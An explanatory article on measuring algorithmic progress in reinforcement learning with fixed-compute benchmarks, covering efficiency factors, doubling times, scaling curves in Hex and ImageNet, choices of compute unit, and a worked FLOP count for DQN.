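# Measuring algorithmic progress with fixed-compute benchmarks in reinforcement learning

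## What is a fixed-compute benchmark, and why hold compute fixed?

A fixed-compute benchmark in reinforcement learning tests how well an agent performs after training on a stated amount of computation. Researchers also do the reverse, taking an earlier agent's score and looking for the least computation a newer method needs to match it. Both approaches control for compute, so a difference between an agent from 2018 and one from 2024 is evidence about their methods. The goal is to measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that yields more performance from the same compute, or the same performance from less.

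### Agents, compute and experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it observes the environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In a video game the reward might be the points gained, and in Go it might be a single 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the average total reward per episode, which is one run from start to finish. In two-player games the agent often learns by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Its opponents then improve as it does, and it doesn't need records of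 human games.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the agent. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10^18 FLOP in a day. In reinforcement learning, some operations run the policy to generate play, and others update the policy based on the results.

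Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name three factors behind advances in AI: algorithmic innovation, data and compute. In reinforcement learning, the data are the agent's own experience, which makes data and compute harder to separate. Generating experience in a simulator takes compute, so the two tend to rise together. But compute can also rise without new experience. A larger network can use more FLOP to learn from the same number of games, and an agent can train on stored games many times without playing new ones. For a physical robot, experience may be harder to obtain than compute.

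### Why a record score is ambiguous

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a team trains an agent on a racing game with 10^18 FLOP and sets a record of 400 points. Three years later another team reaches 800 points with a new method, 10^20 FLOP and a hundred times as many practice races. The record has doubled. How much of that is due to the new method? The two scores contain no answer. To get one, somebody has to train both methods at several budgets and draw each method's scaling curve, its performance plotted against training compute:

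| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 250 | 400 |
| 10^18 | 400 | 520 |
| 10^19 | 550 | 660 |
| 10^20 | 700 | 800 |

On these numbers, the old method would have scored 700 with more compute, so the larger budget alone accounts for 300 of the 400 extra points. If the old method had instead stalled at 420 points however long it trained, nearly the whole gain would have come from the new method, but the published scores would be the same in both cases.

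Even with the full table, dividing the points between method and compute is a little arbitrary, because the split depends on which is changed first. Switching methods adds 100 points if the budget has already been raised and 120 if it hasn't. The table also doesn't separate compute from experience, since both methods ran more races when they had more compute. Separating the two would require more runs with a capped number of races.

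Computer scientists avoid this confusion on classic problems by measuring how much computation an algorithm uses instead of the quality of its output. A sorting algorithm either sorts the list or doesn't, so researchers compare algorithms by how fast the number of operations grows with the length of the list. As Hernandez and Brown point out, machine learning has no equally clear notion of problem difficulty, and most papers report a better score without separating the contribution of extra computation. Scores are also hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much bigger achievement than raising it from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown therefore hold performance constant and count the operations needed to reach it.

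Compute is counted in operations, rather than dollars or days, to leave out the effects of better chips, lower cloud prices and programmers leaving less of the chip idle. All three reduce the dollar cost of training. In DAWNBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, less than a year after the contest was announced. Hernandez and Brown put the fall in FLOP for the same accuracy at about tenfold over four years, though the two factors are not strictly comparable because their baselines differ. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, also distinguishes operation counts from dollar costs. It treats sample efficiency (how few interactions an agent needs to reach a given performance) as a separate measure that matters most where data are scarce.

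### Fixed target, fixed budget, milestone

A fixed-target measure compares the compute needed to reach a stated performance level at different dates. If C(s) is the compute a method needs to reach score s, the result is the ratio C_old(s) / C_new(s), called the efficiency factor. In the racing example, the old method needs 10^18 FLOP to reach 400 points and the new one needs 10^17, so the factor is 10. This ratio is useful because it has the same meaning in Go as in a racing game. It also multiplies with gains in hardware, so a method that is ten times as efficient, run on chips that deliver five times as many operations per dollar, makes the old result fifty times cheaper. However, a fixed-target measure can only track progress after some method has reached the target, so it misses whatever advance made that first success possible.

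A fixed-budget measure compares the performance reached with a stated amount of compute across dates. At 10^18 FLOP, for example, the racing score rose from 400 to 520. This measure is the more natural choice when older methods would never reach the new level with any amount of compute, or when a university group owns one machine and wants to know what to run on it. It also makes for a fair contest between methods. Its drawback is that it gives progress in points, and nobody can say whether 120 points of racing is more progress than 50 points of Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their match.

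A compute-limited milestone is reached when an agent matches a named earlier agent within a stated compute budget by a given date. One example is "By the end of next year, someone reaches 400 points with at most 10^17 FLOP." Milestones suit forecasting because the outcome is yes or no, and one documented training run is enough to establish a yes. They are less useful for measuring the speed of progress, because a result that was possible by a certain date may also have been possible two years earlier, when nobody was interested in trying.

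### Where the idea comes from

Researchers wanted to separate better methods from better machines before modern reinforcement learning existed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs that look for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula), chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some kinds of machine learning. She wanted to learn how fast software improves, as a guide to what might happen once AI systems do the improving themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013), which published the report, applied the fixed-budget idea when it described algorithmic progress as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware".

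Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For most domains she could not hold hardware fixed, so she subtracted an estimate of hardware's share from total progress. In Go, experiments suggested that doubling computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, with diminishing returns above it. From this she judged that hardware could account for around half of the programs' improvement.

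One of Grace's chess sources shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of hardware and software. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, virtually all the progress at the top between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump around the end of 2008. The association had just moved to much faster computers, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had just taken the lead, so nobody could tell from that list alone which change was responsible. Grace found large jumps on two other lists whose hardware had stayed the same. The Swedish jump was larger by about 120 points, which matched the average gain for programs on the Swedish list. Comparing it with the constant-hardware lists therefore made it possible to see that both changes mattered.

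In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time behind each record had increased around ten-thousandfold since 1990, so she left open how much of the growth came from algorithms. She also warned that people tend to measure and write about areas where progress is fast, so many of her estimates are better read as optimistic than typical. The figures are old, and AI Impacts, a research group that hosts a summary of the report, cautions that machine learning in particular has since moved faster.

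Grace recommended acquiring historical algorithms and running them on modern hardware. Bixby had already done this for mixed-integer programming, which deals with planning problems in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as deciding which coal mines to close or which ships to send. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes the test. In late 2007 he recompiled twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, for a set of identical machines and ran each on 1,892 real-world problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the next by taking the geometric mean of the ratios of their solution times. Multiplying these means together gave a total speed-up of over 29,000-fold, none of it due to faster machines. Gurobi, a rival solver that started at about the level of the last CPLEX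 version tested, added a further factor of 16.2 by 2012. Hernandez and Brown plotted the combined series against release dates and found a twofold speed-up every 13 months over some twenty years. They credit Moore's law, the steady growth in the density of computer chips, with a speed-up of about 1,500-fold over the same period.

This is about as clean as such a measurement gets, but it still needs care. Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, as Hernandez and Brown note, and had an incentive to show large progress. They also observe that the time limit makes the early versions look faster than they were, since a problem that might have taken a year is recorded as taking 30,000 seconds. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison by Lodi that shows how much such choices matter. Lodi compared the first and last of Bixby's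 CPLEX versions under the same time limit and got a mean speed-up of 67.9, hundreds of times smaller than Bixby's 29,000 for the same span of software. The time limit is the likeliest reason. The early version solved only 15% of the problems, so most of its failures were averaged in at the limit, whereas Bixby compared neighbouring versions and left out problems that neither could solve.

Koch and colleagues, one of whom works for the maker of another commercial solver, compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster and mixed-integer algorithms about 50 times faster. The algorithmic gain amounts to a doubling roughly every three and a half years, far slower than every 13 months. They add that the 50-fold figure considerably understates the progress, because the old programs could not solve many problems that now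 take seconds, so no speed-up can be calculated for them. They also acknowledge that an experimenter can produce any speed-up factor by adding problems that the old programs cannot solve and raising the time limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, gives a speed-up of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, but that range again combines gains from algorithms and hardware.

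*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested satisfiability (SAT) solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 Pentium III, with 900 seconds per problem. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). This suggests that twenty years of software progress improved performance about as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

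For learning agents the obstacle was more basic, because papers often did not report the resources used. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* that researchers should report both a system's performance and the resources it uses: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation and time. For twenty systems that play Atari video games, they found only a partial account of the computation in seventeen cases and no account of the hardware in any. They had to estimate many of the missing figures from the type of method or from later papers. For DeepMind's Go programs, they converted different kinds of chip into a common unit, for example by counting one second-generation TPU (Google's own AI chip) as 36 graphics processors.

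They proposed counting as progress anything that pushes out the Pareto front, the set of systems that no rival beats on one dimension without losing on another. On a plot of performance against compute, a fixed-budget measure tracks the front along one vertical line, and a fixed-target measure tracks it along one horizontal line. They recognized the limits of such a plot. AlphaZero was not on their front for Go, but they still called it a breakthrough because the same method also played chess and shogi, and generality was not one of the axes.

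Hernandez and Brown's 2020 paper held performance fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. Its main result was in image recognition, where training to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, took 44 times less compute by 2019. OpenAI undertook to track such efficiency records publicly, starting with image recognition and translation, and invited other researchers to submit theirs. The paper covered reinforcement learning only in two short comparisons, in Go and the video game Dota 2, each largely the work of a single research group.

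## How does matching an earlier agent become a rate of progress?

To turn a match between two agents into a rate, researchers combine the efficiency factor, F = C_old / C_new, with the time t between the agents. The result is the doubling time T:

T = t / log2(F)

The base-2 logarithm of the efficiency gain is the number of doublings. Hernandez and Brown estimated an eightfold gain for AlphaZero in Go, which is three doublings, so if it took 12 months, each doubling took 4 months. They estimated a fivefold gain for a retrained Dota 2 agent, which is 2.32 doublings, so if it took two months, each doubling took about 26 days (they report 25).

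With a doubling time of T months, the growth factor per year is 2^(12/T). A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, and a 26-day doubling time means more than 15,000-fold growth. The size of the second figure is a good reason not to treat a rate measured over two months as an annual rate. The formula gives the average rate over the interval measured, and applying it to any other interval assumes exponential growth, which can't be established by comparing only two agents.

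The new agent usually ends up better than the old one, so researchers also have to find the point in its training when it matched the old one's score. In one of Hernandez and Brown's translation estimates, Seq2Seq, a translation network, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer, an architecture published three years later, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total but reached Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. The efficiency gain is therefore a factor of 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18), or 61, and the doubling time is six months. Using the Transformer's total instead would give a factor of 12 and a doubling time of ten months.

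### Why the factor depends on the target

Suppose we plot performance against the logarithm of compute for an old and a new method. The horizontal gap between the curves at a given performance level is the logarithm of the efficiency factor, and the vertical gap at a given compute budget is the gain in performance. If the new curve is the old one shifted to the left, the efficiency factor is the same at every performance level, so any level can serve as the target.

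The curves in the invented racing game from the previous section are not parallel, so the factor depends on the target score. It was 10 at 400 points. If we draw straight lines between the points in that table, it is about 6 at 550 points and 5 at 700. The two methods were three years apart, so the doubling time is 11 months with the lowest target and 15 with the highest, each correct for its target.

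Curves can also cross. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compare this to how a program whose running time grows in proportion to problem size can be slower on small problems than one whose running time grows with the square of the size, if the first has large overheads. They cite a test by Karpathy, who gave a miniature Vision Transformer (a modern image network) the same compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten zip codes and got poor results. A comment in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the study, adds that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. Below the crossing point the efficiency factor is less than 1, so a low target makes a real advance look like a decline in efficiency.

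If the old method levels off below the target, there is no C_old and the factor is undefined. At most, one can give a lower bound by dividing the largest budget on which the old method failed by the compute the new one needed. Sometimes the old method might reach the target, but only with more compute than is available. Hernandez and Brown suggest extending its scaling curve in such cases.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the factor varies for a real pair of methods. They trained small language models at a range of sizes, using Transformers and LSTMs (the recurrent networks that came before Transformers). They measured performance by the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text, minus an estimated floor that no model can get below. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to bring the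 remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times less to bring it down to 2.5.

The difference arises because the remaining loss fell faster with compute C for Transformers, in proportion to C^−0.093, than for LSTMs, in proportion to C^−0.067. To match an LSTM trained with compute C_old, a Transformer therefore needs less compute by a factor that grows as C_old^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C_old^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles this factor, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute instead of a single multiplier.

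A doubling time needs a named reference method as well as a named target, because the growth rate can depend on the reference. Suppose laboratories keep training the same "mixture of experts" Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each input, on larger budgets every year. Its efficiency factor relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. The factor stays at 2 when the reference is an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate is zero.

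Extending an old curve is risky for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language models had become 3,360 times more efficient in total by 2023, but they extrapolated most of that gain from runs far smaller than those of 2023. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two slopes by a quarter, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

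### From compute to playing strength in Hex

Researchers can also use a scaling curve to convert a saving in compute into a gain in performance. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured such curves for Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size and because a program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones could therefore set perfect play at zero Elo and rate everything else against it.

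Jones trained about 200 agents with a fast version of AlphaZero, a method that learns by self-play and looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents during training and played them against each other. Each pair played 1,024 games, with each agent playing black in half. The training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

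Each run followed a rough S-shape, starting at random play, improving and then levelling off. Jones took the best rating at each amount of compute across all the runs and called the result the compute frontier, which is the method's scaling curve. A single run's learning curve is a poor substitute because a run can level off when a larger network using the same method would have kept improving.

Between random and perfect play, the frontier rises by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that these are the same odds as in a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins.

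If a new method has a frontier with the same slope, shifted to the left, its gain at a fixed budget is

gain in Elo = 500 × log10(F)

At this slope, an eightfold efficiency gain would add about 450 Elo, enough to win about 93% of games against the old method at equal compute. A fivefold gain would add about 350 Elo, enough to win 88%. The slope is specific to Hex and to this way of training, so the same gains would add different amounts of Elo in Go. The conversion also fails near the ends of the curve. An agent that already plays perfectly gains no Elo from a better method, even though the method still saves just as much compute.

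The slope is uncertain too. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which isn't true in every game. As a check, Jones rated every agent by its results against a single top player. The frontiers were noisier but had a similar shape. Their slope was about 600, which would make the eightfold gain worth 540 Elo.

The gain can also be expressed in board size. The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each increase in board size, so a method seven times as efficient across the board sizes would reach perfect play on a board one size larger with the same compute. Jones also found that frontiers fitted on small boards predicted those on larger boards well, and that the error shrank as the fit included more sizes.

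Jones's agents use compute when they play as well as when they train, because they search through possible moves. On the 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a 15-fold reduction in playing compute, down to the smallest possible search. Raising the search from 64 positions per move to 512 therefore has the same effect as almost a sixfold increase in training compute. A researcher who gave a new agent the larger search but counted only training compute would report a nearly sixfold efficiency gain even if the training method had not improved.

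### How much hangs on one threshold: AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by comparing how much training compute networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of passes through the training images by the number of images and the operations per image. AlexNet made 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network that needed the least compute, matched its accuracy in 4 passes at 0.39 billion. That is about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per image, so it used about 44 times less compute.

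AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes. The remaining 28 passes used almost a third of its compute and added 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped at pass 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30 instead of 44. They report this and say they saw no way to correct for it without making the measurement much harder to explain. The problem arises wherever the old method's learning curve is nearly flat, because a tiny change in the target then causes a large change in C_old.

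The effect on the doubling time is smaller, because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the factor. Over seven years, a factor of 44 gives a doubling time of 15.4 months and a factor of 30 gives 17.1. The length of the period matters about as much. The paper's abstract gives seven years, but its table of results gives six. Only seven is close to the stated doubling time of 16 months, since a factor of 44 over six years would give 13.

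The training recipe made a bigger difference. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network's parameters. The standard recipe cut it tenfold after 30 passes, so many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly pass 31. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, while final accuracy hardly changed. Researchers had designed the standard recipe for the best final accuracy and had not tuned it to reach 79.1% quickly.

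VGG-11, another network they tested, shows why a single target can mislead. It finished at about 87% accuracy, well above AlexNet, but needed about 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to reach AlexNet's level. Its efficiency factor at that target is therefore 0.72, which counts as a step backwards. It has no efficiency factor at 87%, because AlexNet never reached that accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend heavily on the target, so they tried a second one, ResNet-50's accuracy (92.9%). For this target they report a tenfold gain over four years and a doubling time of 17 months. These figures don't match, because a tenfold gain in four years gives a doubling time of 14 months. Either doubling time is fairly close to the 16 months they report for AlexNet.

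### Fitting a model to many results

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu did their study, objects that such estimates depend on the exact benchmark and threshold. With an easy threshold, extra compute alone soon brings the early models up to the target, so better methods seem to contribute little. With a hard one, early models might need any amount of compute, and methods get nearly all the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how long the required compute took to halve at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only the network's single best guess:

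| Accuracy target | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving times vary more than tenfold, but most of that variation comes from the last row, where the target is slightly above what the best recent networks reached without additional training data. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time barely changes, which is consistent with Hernandez and Brown's finding that their two targets gave similar rates. The choice of threshold can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because at AlexNet's accuracy on this measure, about 63%, the table implies a halving time of less than eight months, which is less than half the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found.

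Instead of choosing a threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results, using a dataset built on 124 image-recognition models. They took at most three models from each paper and left out re-implementations. In their model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped functions, one of compute and one of data. The compute term is

a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

and the data term has the same form. The compute term represents effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. It rises when researchers use more compute, and also with each passing year as methods improve. The estimates were b = 0.159 and c = 0.154. Doubling the compute adds c × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of better methods adds 0.159. Better methods were therefore worth a doubling of compute about every eight months. Refitting the model to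 resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25.

The same model divides past gains between methods, compute and data. In the racing example, the new method added 100 or 120 points, depending on whether the budget or the method changed first. Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, which average over all possible orders and would give 110 here. They attribute between 25% and 71% of the gains between well-known networks to better methods, depending on which two are compared.

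Epoch AI offers two reasons why its doubling time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's: AlexNet sets a low threshold, and a re-implementation of an old network benefits from newer software, which makes the old network look better than it was. Faster software libraries are a weak example of such a benefit when compute is measured in operations, since a faster library can do the same operations in less time. A better example comes from Hernandez and Brown, who believe the version of AlexNet they used started from better initial parameters than the original. Their 16-month doubling time is well inside Epoch AI's interval, so the two results don't conflict.

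The fitted model uses far more evidence than a single pair of networks, but it avoids choosing a threshold partly by assuming that each year adds the same amount to the compute term at every budget. It therefore could not have produced different rates for small and large networks. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a separate one for each year, and they warn against concluding that progress really was constant. Reporting a range is a simpler way to handle the problem. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports Atari doubling times of around 10 to 18 months, depending on the task and performance level.

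### Every result or only the records?

Researchers must also decide which results to include in a trend. Hernandez and Brown calculated how much compute each of sixteen networks needed to reach AlexNet's level, but their trend includes only the six, counting AlexNet itself, that held the record for least compute at some point. The other ten, such as VGG-11, don't affect it. The trend therefore shows how little compute anyone could have used to reach the target by a given date, which is the relevant quantity for a compute-limited milestone.

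Records can only improve, so if someone underestimates the compute behind one result, that result stays on the record line until a better one replaces it. In a fit to all results, the error would partly average out. There are also few records to work with. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked a fitted estimate using models that needed less compute than any before them, measuring both the fall in compute at fixed capability and the rise in capability at fixed compute. The data had too few starting models at different scales to show whether the rate depends on scale.

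Fitting every publication uses more data, but it mixes in models whose creators weren't trying to save compute. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that the fit can also be biased because laboratories decide how much compute to spend after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in small experiments. The estimate of algorithmic progress is too low if better algorithms get bigger budgets, because the fit attributes some of their gains to compute, and too high if they get smaller ones.

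The two approaches can give very different estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through only the most compute-efficient language models of 2023 to 2025, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year, with efficiency doubling every two to three months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found about a threefold gain a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months. The choice of models can't explain the whole gap, because the earlier estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the initial training on text, while MIRI's also includes later training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and says that relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten.

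Short doubling times are especially fragile, because they tend to come from short intervals with only two data points. An exponential curve passes exactly through any two points, so nothing is left over to show how good the fit is. The table gives the effect of plausible errors on three of Hernandez and Brown's results:

| Measured gain | Doubling time | If the true factor is half or double | If the interval is off by a month |
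|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in 7 years | 15.4 months | 18.8 or 13.0 months | 15.2 to 15.6 months |
| 8-fold in 12 months | 4 months | 6 or 3 months | 3.7 to 4.3 months |
| 5-fold in 2 months | 26 days | 46 or 18 days | 13 to 39 days |

The dates can easily be off by a month, because an agent finishes training, plays a public match and appears in a paper at different times. A month's error hardly affects the AlexNet trend but can halve the estimated Dota 2 doubling time.

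Even with exact dates, a burst of progress may not last. Hernandez and Brown caution against treating the Go and Dota 2 rates like those for image recognition and translation. If efficiency in Go had improved only threefold more in the five years after the eightfold gain, the total would have been 24-fold in six years. That is a doubling time of 15.7 months, about the same as in image recognition.

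## How should the compute budget and the target be specified?

The two compute figures used to calculate an efficiency factor must cover the same work and use the same unit. Researchers state budgets in FLOP, hours on a specific chip, wall-clock hours or dollars, and the choice of unit can affect which of two methods looks better.

### Four units for a budget

FLOP counts come closest to isolating the method, but they miss some real gains. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that their counts leave out gains from lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second by storing each number in fewer bits. A method that still learns well at low precision saves time and money without reducing the FLOP count.

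Hours on a named chip are easier to enforce, since an organiser needs only the machine and a clock. But the results then depend on engineering as well as the method, because a well-written program keeps the chip busier. The amount of computation allowed also depends on numerical precision. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre graphics card (GPU) from 2017, performs at most about 15 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and about eight times as many on 16-bit ones. Two hours on a V100 allow up to about 10^17 FLOP for an entrant using 32-bit numbers and nearly 10^18 for one using 16-bit numbers.

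If a wall-clock budget doesn't specify the machine, the compute it allows also depends on how many chips a team has. Dorner reports that DeepMind's Atari agent DQN took 9.5 days in 2015 to train on 200 million frames (screen images) of a game, while DeepMind's MuZero took 12 hours in 2019 to train on 20 billion. MuZero processed 1,900 times as many frames per second, but it ran on tens of Google's AI chips.

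Training time can fall even while compute rises. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed. The network in its image-recognition task needed about 64 passes through the training images when each update used about 4,000 images, and more than 80 when each update used about 16,000. The larger updates required roughly 30% more computation to reach the same accuracy, but they can be spread over more chips, so a company with enough hardware finishes sooner by using the less efficient method.

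A budget set in dollars also depends on the price of cloud computing. Dorner notes that one entry in the DAWNBench contest cut the training time 808-fold, from over ten days to 18 minutes, but cut the cost only about ninefold. He also points out that the contest's 184-fold fall in cost might be 88-fold instead, because a second early entry cost less than half as much as the first.

| Unit | What affects the result besides the method |
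|---|---|
| FLOP | Which operations the researcher includes |
| Hours on a named chip | How busy the program keeps the chip, and at what precision |
| Wall-clock time | The same, plus the number and speed of the chips |
| Dollars | The same, plus prices |

Papers often use a fifth unit, the training step, which is convenient but can be badly misleading. *MiniZero* (2023) compares versions of AlphaZero on 8 × 8 Othello. The standard version, which ran 200 search simulations per move, took 379 seconds for every 200 training steps, while a variant that ran two simulations per move took 23 seconds. In equal time, the standard version completed 60,000 steps and the variant 972,000, and they ended up about equally strong. Limiting both to the same number of steps would have given the standard version 16 times as much computing time as the variant.

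A benchmark for measuring algorithmic progress should set its compute limit in FLOP and also record the chip, the hours and the numerical precision used. The difficulty is deciding which FLOP to count.

### What a count can leave out

Most compute counts cover only the neural network. The largest omission is often the simulator, the program that runs the game or the physics. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) reports that the simulator typically takes 50 to 90% of training time. Counting its FLOP would not always help, because an emulator of an old games console works almost entirely with whole numbers and so performs hardly any floating-point operations. The budget needs to list the simulator's processor time separately, in core-hours.

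The compute used for search is easier to count, but it is often forgotten. Minigo, the Go program in MLPerf, combines self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero does. According to *RL-Scope* (2021), a study of where reinforcement-learning programs spend their time, Minigo plays games, labels each position with the eventual result, trains a new network, and repeats this cycle 1,000 times by default. Each move in self-play involves many runs of the network, all of which belong in the training count. Search during the final test needs a separate limit because an agent can make up for less training with more search, as Jones found in Hex.

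Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of each network, and they note that this can mislead in both directions. An automated search for a better network design may use far more compute than the final run, so the count leaves out much of the compute behind the result. Other improvements make training less sensitive to its settings, which saves many failed attempts, but the count leaves out those savings too.

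A compute budget can miss even more when an agent relies on prior data. The agent may benefit from compute that someone else used to pretrain its network, or from the practice of the people whose demonstrations it learns from. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that MineRL, a series of contests in the video game Minecraft, supplied recordings of people playing that totalled 60 million frames. Agents could collect only 8 million frames of their own, which is about 114 hours of play, compared with more than 800 hours in the recordings. In 2019 one team trained its agent entirely on the recordings, so the agent used no experience by the contest's measure. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team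 came second.

### Counting the compute behind DQN

DQN (deep Q-network), DeepMind's 2015 agent for Atari games, is a convenient example for a full count of compute. Its network takes the screen as input and estimates, for each possible action, the total reward the agent can expect afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It chooses an action once every four frames, so 200 million frames give 50 million decisions. After every four decisions, it updates the network on 32 randomly chosen stored experiences, for a total of 12.5 million updates. Daley and Amato (2021) restate these settings in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*.

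The first step is the cost of running the network once, called a forward pass. DeepMind's 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, describes a network that takes four small grey images as input and processes them in five layers. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of some of the layer's inputs, so it costs one multiplication and one addition per input:

| Layer | Outputs | Inputs per output | Multiply-adds |
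|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8 × 8 × 4 | 3.28 million |
| Convolution 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 4 × 4 × 32 | 2.65 million |
| Convolution 3 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 3 × 3 × 64 | 1.81 million |
| Fully connected | 512 | 3,136 | 1.61 million |
| Output | up to 18 | 512 | 0.01 million |

A forward pass takes 9.35 million multiply-adds, or about 19 million FLOP, counting each multiply-add as two operations. Some authors count it as one, which would halve every figure below.

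Playing takes one forward pass per decision:

50 million × 19 million ≈ 0.1 × 10^16 FLOP

Learning takes much more. The 12.5 million updates use 32 memories each, or 400 million in all, which means that the agent learns from each decision about eight times. For every memory, the network evaluates the screen on which the agent acted. An older copy of the network evaluates the screen that followed, which provides the target for the estimate. The program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at the cost of about two forward passes. That makes four passes per memory:

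400 million × 4 × 19 million ≈ 3.0 × 10^16 FLOP

The total is about 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP per game, of which learning accounts for 97%. The backward pass can skip some work in the first layer, which lowers the total to about 2.8 × 10^16, and updating the parameters adds less than 1%. Leaving out the older copy of the network, an easy mistake, would lower the total by about a quarter. For all 49 games in DeepMind's experiment, the total is about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

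Spread over the reported training time of 9.5 days, or about 820,000 seconds, this compute averages 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP per second. A high-end graphics card of the period had a peak of roughly 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The arithmetic would have taken about two hours at that speed and less than nine hours at a quarter of it, so arithmetic was not the bottleneck.

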